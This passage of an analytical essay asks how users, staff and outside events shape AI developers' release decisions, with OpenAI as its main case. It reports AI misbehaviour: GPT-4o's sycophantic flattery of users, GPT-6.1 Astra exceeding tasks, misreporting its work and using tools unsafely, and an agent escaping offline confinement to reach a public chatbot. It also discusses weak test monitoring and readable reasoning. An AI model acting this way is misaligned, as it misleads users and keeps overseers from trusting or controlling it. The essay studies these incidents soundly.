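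The difference was clearest for money. Organisations with larger political budgets scored higher on both kinds of influence rating but got less of what they wanted, and all three relationships were statistically significant. One possible reason is that people assume money buys influence, or notice expensive campaigns and miss quiet meetings. Another is that organisations spend most where they face strong opposition, so they may lose often but would lose more if they spent nothing. Oeri and colleagues also describe earlier research by Heike Klüver in which an organisation was more likely to succeed when its whole camp had more economic power, but less likely when the organisation itself had more. The wealth of a group's allies may matter more than its own.

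Even if everyone surveyed named investors as the most powerful group at AI developers, that would not show that investors usually get their way. Survey questions should also be about particular decisions. Respondents asked how influential investors are at OpenAI in general have to average over model launches, pricing and products they know nothing about. Asking what OpenAI would have done with adult mode if investors had not objected at least makes them consider the right comparison.

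### Combining the methods

In 1999, Arts and Verschuren proposed a more systematic approach, the EAR instrument, which Dür describes. It combines each group's view of its own influence (E, for ego), the views of other key participants (A, for alter), and the researcher's own analysis through process tracing (R). For adult mode, a researcher could ask the advisers whether they had changed the decision, ask managers, staff and investors the same question, and then check whether the plan changed after the advisers objected.

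Process tracing tends to underestimate influence because it misses steps that leave no evidence. Dür suggests that combining it with preference attainment, which tends to overestimate influence, may correct some of the error. But using both methods takes more time, so researchers can study fewer decisions, and there is no agreed way to reconcile conflicting results.

When accounts conflict, the researcher should check them against the order of events rather than average them. Suppose the advisers say they stopped the launch of adult mode, managers say the advisers were irrelevant, and the researcher finds that the product team cancelled the launch the morning after the advisers threatened to resign. That sequence supports the advisers' account, and managers have a reason to deny that they gave in. If the team had cancelled the launch a week before the threat, and nobody had expected one,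 the threat could not have caused the decision, even if the advisers sincerely believed it had. People may also agree only because they share a source. Advisers, managers and investors might all say investors were decisive after reading the same Financial Times article, so the researcher should ask each of them how they know and whether they thought so before the article appeared.

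## Do users' preferences change what is released?

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and almost none of them could tell an interviewer whether they had changed a release. Their preferences reach OpenAI's managers through measured behaviour (the ratings they give, the versions they choose and how often they come back) and through voiced demands, such as complaints, petitions and threats to cancel. A cancellation can be both, since it appears in the company's figures and often comes with an angry post.

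Users' ratings and complaints can lead a developer to opposite decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT partly because of users' ratings, then withdrew it a few days later, probably in part because users complained.

### Ratings, tests and the choice of metric

Users' ratings can affect a model before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers train a model on good example answers, then have it respond to prompts. They score the responses with several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the company's rules and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

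A simplified version of the total score is

reward = (1 − w) × other signals + w × user approval,

where w is the weight that engineers give to approval. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.5 on approval, while flattery scores 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, honesty wins by 0.74 to 0.58. With w at 0.5, flattery wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Users like flattery equally well in both cases, but the engineers have changed how much their liking counts.

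Before a full launch, developers often run an A/B test. They give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users, leave another group on the old one, and compare how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version.

This is good causal evidence of the model's effect on users. To establish that users influenced the release, we also need to know what managers did with the result. If managers launch whenever the new version scores better, different user preferences would have led to a different decision. Users then have influence by Nagel's definition, even though they didn't request anything.

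Managers also choose the metric, and the choice can settle the outcome. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Rated answers that get a thumbs-up | 70% | 75% |
| Users who return the next day | 40% | 42% |
| Users who still think the advice was good a month later | 60% | 52% |

All three rows measure something users want. A manager will launch the new version if they look only at the first two, but not if they wait for the third.

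OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get what they came for. But OpenAI also tracks whether users return each day, week or month, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This measure is reasonable if people return because ChatGPT helped them, but return rates also rise if people come back for praise or companionship.

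### The update that flattered people

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives the fullest outside account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Employees came to call one of these HH. In A/B tests, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

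HH combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means excessive flattery and agreement, including agreement with a user's doubts, anger or rash plans. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified sycophancy, but doesn't estimate how much of it they caused.

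Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its scores on the company's other tests were good. OpenAI had to choose between the two, and it launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". This is unusually direct evidence of users' influence, since the company names the deciding factor in a decision it regrets. OpenAI may have had some reason to stress that factor, because following users sounds better than ignoring staff. But the Times's sources also say that performance metrics outweighed the testers' doubts.

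The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reports that on 25 April Altman agreed with a user who had called the model "very yes-man like" and said he would fix it. Late on 27 April, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with users' messages. On 28 April they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users got that version first, according to Fortune.

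Altman promised a fix only after users had complained, which is consistent with the complaints having caused the reversal. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its published rules for model behaviour forbade sycophancy, and some of its testers already had doubts. OpenAI can also withdraw an update without a public outcry. In June 2025 it reversed a change to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected more content flags, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Without the complaints, OpenAI might still have withdrawn HH, though probably not over a single weekend.

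The people who complained did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI went back to its March version, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic, as Altman implied when he referred to "the last couple of" updates. An older version would have flattered people less, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### What did the testers report?

The two accounts of the testing differ on whether staff raised sycophancy as an issue. OpenAI wrote that it "wasn't explicitly flagged" in internal hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The article places the channel before the launch decision but doesn't date it.

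Both accounts could be literally true. A discussion on Slack might not count as a formal flag, and OpenAI admits that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". How much influence users had depends on how much the people who approved the launch knew. They may have let users' approval outweigh only a vague report that the model felt off or, if they had read the channel, a specific warning that proved correct. The channel's first messages and a record of who read them would show which it was.

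The A/B test probably could not have revealed the worst harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test of 10,000. An update could seriously harm those seven and still raise the average rating. Over the following months the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not show how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

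OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These changes would reduce the influence of users' immediate reactions, although OpenAI can claim to be serving what users want in the long run.

But usage remained a target. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Employees could pursue that goal with better answers as well as with flattery, but they knew their managers would be counting daily users.

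A decision that December shows how such a target might affect safeguards. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it added a router, software that sent hard questions to slower reasoning models. The router also sent conversations that showed signs of distress to models better equipped for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest subscription. A source familiar with the matter said the long waits had reduced daily use. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat and its new default model scored better on safety tests.

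Cost is a serious rival explanation. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and those models are expensive to run. OpenAI kept the router for people on higher-priced subscriptions, who presumably dislike waiting too. This fits the cost explanation slightly better, though these subscribers may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait.

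### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, with no transition period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Some people lost a tool they had fitted into their work, and others felt they had lost a friend. Platformer called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some customers were leaving.

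| Date | What happened to GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI begins removing it as GPT-5 reaches users |
| 8 August 2025 | Altman says it will return for Plus subscribers, and that usage will determine for how long |
| 12 August 2025 | Altman says all paying users have it back, and promises "plenty of notice" of any retirement |
| Late October 2025 | Altman says paying adults will keep it, at least for now |
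| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Individual subscribers lose it |
| 3 April 2026 | Business customers lose it in their custom chatbots |

The August protest is a strong example of users influencing a release decision by voicing their demands. OpenAI had just removed GPT-4o as planned, so it is clear what the company intended to do without the protest, and it began to reverse course the next day. Altman told users "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and later called the sudden removal a mistake, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports. Cancellations may have mattered more to managers than users' arguments did, but the cancellations also reflected what users wanted.

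In January, OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now had the warmth and creative skills that people had missed, and because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had itself affected that figure by deciding who could choose the model and how easily. Only paying users could choose it, and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. If one user in twenty could choose it, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with a choice. The Journal estimated that this 0.1 per cent could be hundreds of thousands of people.

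The announcement did not mention safety. But people briefed on the decision said that officials had explained in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. By then a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. The plaintiffs' lawyers, who have an interest in the claim, credit the suits with forcing the company to act.

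Safety alone cannot explain why OpenAI gave in to users in August but not in February. Three days before it first removed GPT-4o, OpenAI had publicly admitted that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it restored the model anyway. By February, the lawsuits had made the model more expensive to keep, and the newer versions had reduced the revenue OpenAI stood to lose by removing it. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders told investors in early 2026 that growth had slowed after the colder GPT-5 but had recovered thanks to two updates that made the model warmer. They had an interest in telling investors this, but if they believed it, they had less reason to fear another wave of cancellations.

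The protest may also have become narrower. In August it included people who missed the old personality, people whose work had suffered and people who wanted to choose their own model. OpenAI could satisfy some of those who wanted warmth or better creative writing with a new model, which left mainly those who wanted GPT-4o itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment, 13 per cent dependence on the model for work, and 6 per cent both. In a later study of a much larger set of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 10 per cent of the posts that could be classified concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Neither study measures how many customers agreed, since a devoted user may post hundreds of times. More than 20,000 people signed petitions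 against the retirement.

The campaigners gained another six months of access to the model, and OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI has a reason to want customers to believe this, but the changes it lists closely match the complaints.

Users got less from Altman's promise of plenty of notice, as OpenAI gave individual subscribers 15 days' notice. When it announced further retirements in May 2026, it gave users 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. The longer periods may be a delayed concession, or OpenAI may have had less reason to hurry.

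### Whose preferences count as users' preferences?

OpenAI treated different kinds of customer differently. Free users lost GPT-4o in August 2025 and never got it back. Individual subscribers, who could stop paying, got it back within days. When they lost it again the following February, business and education customers could still use it in custom chatbots for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (the API) saw no change in either month. OpenAI already had a published retirement policy for them, presumably because a sudden removal could break their products. Developers therefore had some of what subscribers had to demand, without needing to protest.

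Business customers have probably gained influence since then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and companies. OpenAI responded by improving its coding tool. Calcalist describes GPT-5.4, released in March, as optimised for business use. Managers had a financial reason to prioritise these customers over people who chat for free.

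Heavy users can dominate measured behaviour without paying more. Suppose 10 people each send 50 messages a day and 90 people each send 2. If everyone rates the same share of answers, the 10 heavy users supply 74 per cent of the ratings. Weighting each person equally would avoid this, but a test based on return rates would still favour whatever keeps people coming back.

Heavy use may be a sign that a user is doing badly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the result does not prove that heavy use harmed them. Still, a developer should not assume that its product serves its heaviest users best.

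People who don't use a chatbot leave no ratings and have no subscription to cancel, yet they would suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic that a model helped cause. Opinion polls could show what they want, but a question such as "Should companies develop AI more slowly?" doesn't mention a particular model or the downsides of delaying its release. To connect a poll with a release, a researcher would need a question about the managers' choice, asked before they made it, and some sign that they took the answers into account. In explaining the launches and withdrawals described above, OpenAI cites ratings, usage, complaints and tests, but no polls. It did not ask about releases in its collective alignment project either.

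### Will demand matter more than developers' values?

The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* argues that market forces and regulation will shape AI systems' values more than developers' own values will. According to the post, companies that ignore their customers usually lose them to competitors, and there is no reason for this to stop as AI becomes more general. It concludes that we should worry less about the character of leaders such as Altman and more about markets and institutions. It acknowledges that AI development may become concentrated in a few firms, which would weaken competition. A reader replied that powerful AI could also shift power from states to whoever develops it.

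The history of ChatGPT supports the argument on matters that users notice. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of one of its models because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. GPT-5 was a safer model, but many users disliked its coldness, and OpenAI made later versions warmer.

Developers that face similar demand can still make different choices. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI's launch procedure did not include one in April 2025. Customers did not force either decision. The difference may reflect the companies' values or OpenAI's much larger consumer business. Managers also decide how to interpret demand, since they choose which metric to use, how much weight ratings get in training, and which models people can pick from.

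The argument is weakest for safety decisions that customers cannot observe. Users noticed HH's flattery within a day, but they can't see how well a company protects its model weights or whether it rushed the tests that check if a model helps with biological weapons. Customers who would pay more for a well-secured model can hardly tell which models are well secured, so a developer that neglects security may lose few customers until something goes wrong.

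## Do staff objections change decisions?

If any group without formal authority can change a developer's safety decisions, it is probably the staff. They know the models better than anyone else, and those who run the safety tests can tell whether a test was rushed, which customers can't see. The developer also can't build new models without its staff.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and press for change ("voice"). Managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could easily go elsewhere. But if the people who care most about a problem leave first, fewer remain to complain about it.

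AI researchers can credibly threaten to leave. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that losing staff could be fatal to a developer. The essay cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown, and reports that standout researchers earn $5 million a year or more. The author concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, because leaders control the budgets, and that others will replace those who resign. An engineer who can make training much cheaper is probably harder to replace than a policy researcher, and so has more bargaining power, but may not be the one who objects.

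Staff can also take their complaints to journalists or legislators. Whistleblower law protects some of these disclosures, but staff who speak out can still lose their careers or valuable shares.

Outsiders learn what staff want mostly from those who resign or sign public statements. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he gave up equity to be free to criticise the company. His decision is good evidence of how strongly he felt, but not of what his colleagues thought. Those who stayed may have been satisfied, or may have needed the salary or hoped to do more good from inside.

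The departures also fit Hirschman's warning. Jan Leike, who left that month, had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, working on how to control future AI systems. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough. When he and Sutskever resigned, OpenAI lost two senior people who could have argued for more computing power. It then closed the team and said it was integrating the group into its other research.

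### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, after 95 per cent of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. It looks like the greatest victory that staff have won at an AI developer, but the order of events complicates the picture:

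- **Saturday and Sunday:** Investors, including Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, press for Altman's return. The board negotiates with him but then appoints someone else, Emmett Shear.
- **Late Sunday night:** Microsoft offers to hire Altman.
- **Monday:** Staff threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft, which they say has assured them that there are jobs for everyone. Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, signs too.
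- **Late Tuesday:** The board agrees to Altman's return, and most of the directors leave.

Investors and staff wanted the same thing, so a study that compared preferences with outcomes would count this as a win for both. Investors' pressure was apparently not enough on its own, because the directors resisted it all weekend and gave in only after the staff letter, which is evidence of staff influence. But Microsoft's offer also came after the board had chosen Shear, and it made the staff's threat much more credible. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to find jobs separately, and some would surely have stayed.

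Staff and investors each had influence if the board would have given in only to both groups together. The investors' involvement was unnecessary if the staff would have left even without Microsoft's offer and the board would have yielded to their threat to leave alone. The directors' private messages might show which is true. Sutskever's change of mind also mattered because he was one of only four remaining directors, and he may have had his own reasons for it.

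The letter is weaker evidence of what staff wanted than the 95 per cent figure suggests. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee might have signed out of loyalty to Altman, to save the company, to protect a large payment, or for all of these reasons. Colleagues could also see who had signed, which made it harder to refuse as the total rose, so a secret ballot might have produced a smaller majority.

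As Transformer points out, some of the people most worried about safety apparently did not sign, including Kokotajlo and Leike, though Leike did call on the board to resign. The staff's demand was about who should run OpenAI rather than any particular model. By winning, the staff removed most of the directors who had just shown they were willing to overrule the chief executive.

### Warnings that did not prevail

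Staff have had less success when they asked for more time or stricter testing. In 2024, OpenAI pressed its safety team to finish testing GPT-4o in under a week to meet a fixed launch date in May. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began, as reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A spokesperson said the launch had been stressful for the team but the company "didn't cut corners". A member of OpenAI's preparedness team defended the testing but said the company was rethinking its approach, so the complaints may have affected later launches, if not this one. A year later, OpenAI launched its flattering update to ChatGPT despite testers' doubts.

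The New York Times reported a more serious case at the end of September 2026, in an article reprinted by DT Next. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees told top executives in writing that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no protections.

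The executives' reply is valuable evidence because it gives a reason. They cited the schedule rather than disputing the facts by saying that the existing monitoring was good enough, which suggests that the release date mattered more to them than the employees' concern. However, the Times paraphrased the emails, and the full exchange might show that the executives also questioned the risk. We also don't know whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, but that affects whether the employees were right, not whether they had influence.

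OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security reports seriously, had internal channels for safety concerns, and was strengthening security in research and testing. He conceded it needed to "move faster". Two employees told the Times that managers had brushed aside other questions or acted on them too slowly, which implies that the managers eventually acted on some.

We can't learn from cases like this how often managers ignore warnings. If employees raise ten problems and managers fix nine, the tenth is the one likely to cause an accident and be reported in the news. Managers may also ignore many warnings about problems that never cause visible harm, and outsiders will rarely hear of those either.

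### When managers sign the petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated AI research might soon speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that research. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, when Willison wrote about it.

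A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026) gives the signatories' employers. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. These counts are not adjusted for company size. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so the gap between their rates of support may be wider than the gap between their counts, although many Google employees do not work on AI. Nearly a quarter of all signatories, 267 people, withheld their names.

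The letter's wording probably helped it gain support. People could sign if they wanted the option of slowing down later, even if they opposed slowing down now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Stan (2026) makes the same distinction in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. But Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. A researcher who coded the signatories' position from that article would record a stronger demand than the one they signed.

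Company leaders also signed the letter, so this was not simply a case of staff putting pressure on their managers. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous work, according to *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2026). When both companies endorsed the letter, they were endorsing what their leaders already wanted, or at least were already saying.

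The companies' later actions don't show how much the letter mattered. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about five weeks after the letter. It paused training its most advanced models in September, after more of its agents had exceeded their instructions, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. The signatories hadn't asked for either of these slowdowns, since their request was to the government and concerned the whole industry. Altman had also attributed an earlier pause in training to the Hugging Face break-in. The letter may still have made slowing down easier by showing managers that many researchers at their own and competing companies would accept it.

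### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest recent case for staff influence over a particular model. The company held it back because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model exceeded its tasks, misreported what it had done, and sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said there had been a trade-off, because engineers had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and a more persistent model may also do things nobody authorised.

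A safety team can influence a release by reporting bad test results or by objecting to it. The team's preferences mattered if managers would have released the model had the team been happy with the same results. If anyone who read the results would have stopped the release, the team supplied crucial information but its preferences made no difference. OpenAI's procedures leave much to judgment, so the team's view probably had some influence.

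OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. Its monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. That agent ran on a different model, according to Mint, but another incident involving a newly released model would still have been very embarrassing.

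Officials may have influenced the decision too. OpenAI announced it on 28 September, the day before AI executives, including the company's president, Greg Brockman, were due to meet President Trump at the White House. Also on 28 September, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already released, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The White House meeting might explain only the date of the announcement. To judge whether it also influenced the decision, we would need to know when the test results came in and when managers first agreed to drop the release.

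In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) doubted that the decision was a publicity stunt to make OpenAI's technology look powerful, as he expected some people to claim. Investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems, and OpenAI was giving up the launch just before its annual developer conference. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. These drawbacks make a stunt less likely, though they were limited because OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

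The test results probably explain why OpenAI held back this model in particular. If it had merely wanted to look cautious, it would hardly have added two others to the GPT-6 line only a week earlier. But the results alone may not explain why managers were so strict. Outsiders don't know whether the standard the model failed had changed since the release of GPT-6 Astra. There is a strong case that the test results explain the decision if OpenAI set that standard before 20 September, but if managers raised it afterwards, the recent incidents or fear of officials influenced the release by making the standard stricter.

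### Three dismissals

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff at about the same time. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

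The dispute concerned the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Safety researchers value it because people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. On 1 September, The Information reported that a new technique had made Astra more powerful but its reasoning less transparent. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

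The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

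OpenAI said the three employees had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement published by Financial Express, it cited "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told the Journal that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

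All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Korbak said OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she had reported it after opening a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman later said the access was not a problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

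Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a rule while doing valuable safety work. The vanished messages might have supported either account. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees who used Signal in the same way but had not criticised its plans. In a similar case in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Safety researchers often work with outsiders, so even a fairly applied rule against leaks might affect them more than it affects most engineers.

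In an open letter on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and to honour its promise to bring in outside safety assessors. OpenAI agreed with both aims. Two weeks later it announced that it had tried bringing in assessors from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Because OpenAI made the promise before the letter, the trial is not clear evidence that the letter worked.

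### How fear distorts the evidence

The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because staff will act on what they believe happened. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang worried they would not tell auditors "what's really going on". Korbak and Wang are parties to the dispute, and no public survey shows how widespread the fear is.

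Fear of objecting would make staff preferences harder to measure, and it could make staff look more influential. Suppose safety staff privately oppose ten launches, and managers would delay three of them if staff objected. If staff object to all ten, they succeed 30 per cent of the time. If fear makes them object only when they think they have a good chance, they might challenge four launches, including those three. Their success rate would then be 75 per cent, even though managers made the same ten decisions.

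If the same staff are too afraid to object, managers release all ten models on time, and staff lose the three delays they could have won. A researcher who took silence for agreement would record all ten releases as cases in which staff got what they wanted. Leaving silent groups' positions blank avoids this error, but only confidential surveys could reveal those positions.

### Staff demands since 2018

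The industry's best-known staff protest began in 2018, when thousands of Google employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The following year, Microsoft employees objected to supplying headsets to the US Army, but Microsoft kept the contract. One difference was that Microsoft's contract was worth up to $479 million, while Google's was initially far smaller.

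The table also includes a 2024 letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). The table covers only demands that became public, usually because many people signed something, somebody resigned, or something went wrong, so they are not a random sample.

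| Year and company | What staff wanted | What happened | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Google | Leave Project Maven | Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons; it dropped that promise in 2025 | Bad publicity; the contract was small |
| 2018, Amazon | Stop selling facial recognition to police | Amazon refused, then suspended police use in 2020 | National protests over policing; pressure from civil-rights groups |
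| 2019, Microsoft | Cancel the army headset contract | Microsoft kept it | The contract's value; managers' support for defence work |
| 2023, OpenAI | Reinstate Altman | He returned within days | Investors' pressure; Microsoft's job offer; the share sale |
| 2023–24, OpenAI | Give the Superalignment team the promised computing power | The team's leaders resigned and OpenAI closed it | Other teams' need for chips; conflict over Altman's dismissal |
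| 2024, Google | End a cloud contract with the Israeli government | Google kept it and dismissed about 50 staff after protests | The contract's value; Google's rules against disruption |
| 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Protect staff who disclose risks | OpenAI had already dropped some restrictions on former staff | Press reports about those restrictions |
| 2024–26, OpenAI | Keep erotica out of ChatGPT | OpenAI shelved the feature in March 2026 | Investors' doubts; a faulty age check; cuts to side products |
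| 2026, OpenAI | Monitor models better during tests | No added protections, according to the two employees | Pressure to release on time |
| 2026, several companies | Develop ways to pace AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request | Their leaders already supported it |
| 2026, OpenAI | Address GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in tests | OpenAI shelved the release | Recent incidents; the White House meeting |
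| 2026, OpenAI | Keep models' reasoning readable and admit outside assessors | OpenAI agreed in principle and ran a trial | It had already promised to admit assessors |

Whether a staff demand counts as met can depend on when a researcher scores it. Amazon's employees had clearly failed by the end of 2019, but a year later they had much of what they wanted, after protests that had little to do with them. Google's employees had won by 2019, but the company later withdrew its promise on weapons.

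The table probably understates staff influence over routine matters, because nobody needs to write a petition if an engineer asks for another week of testing and her manager agrees. But the table also leaves out demands that staff never made because they thought them hopeless, and counting those would make staff influence look weaker.

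## How much do investors and business partners decide?

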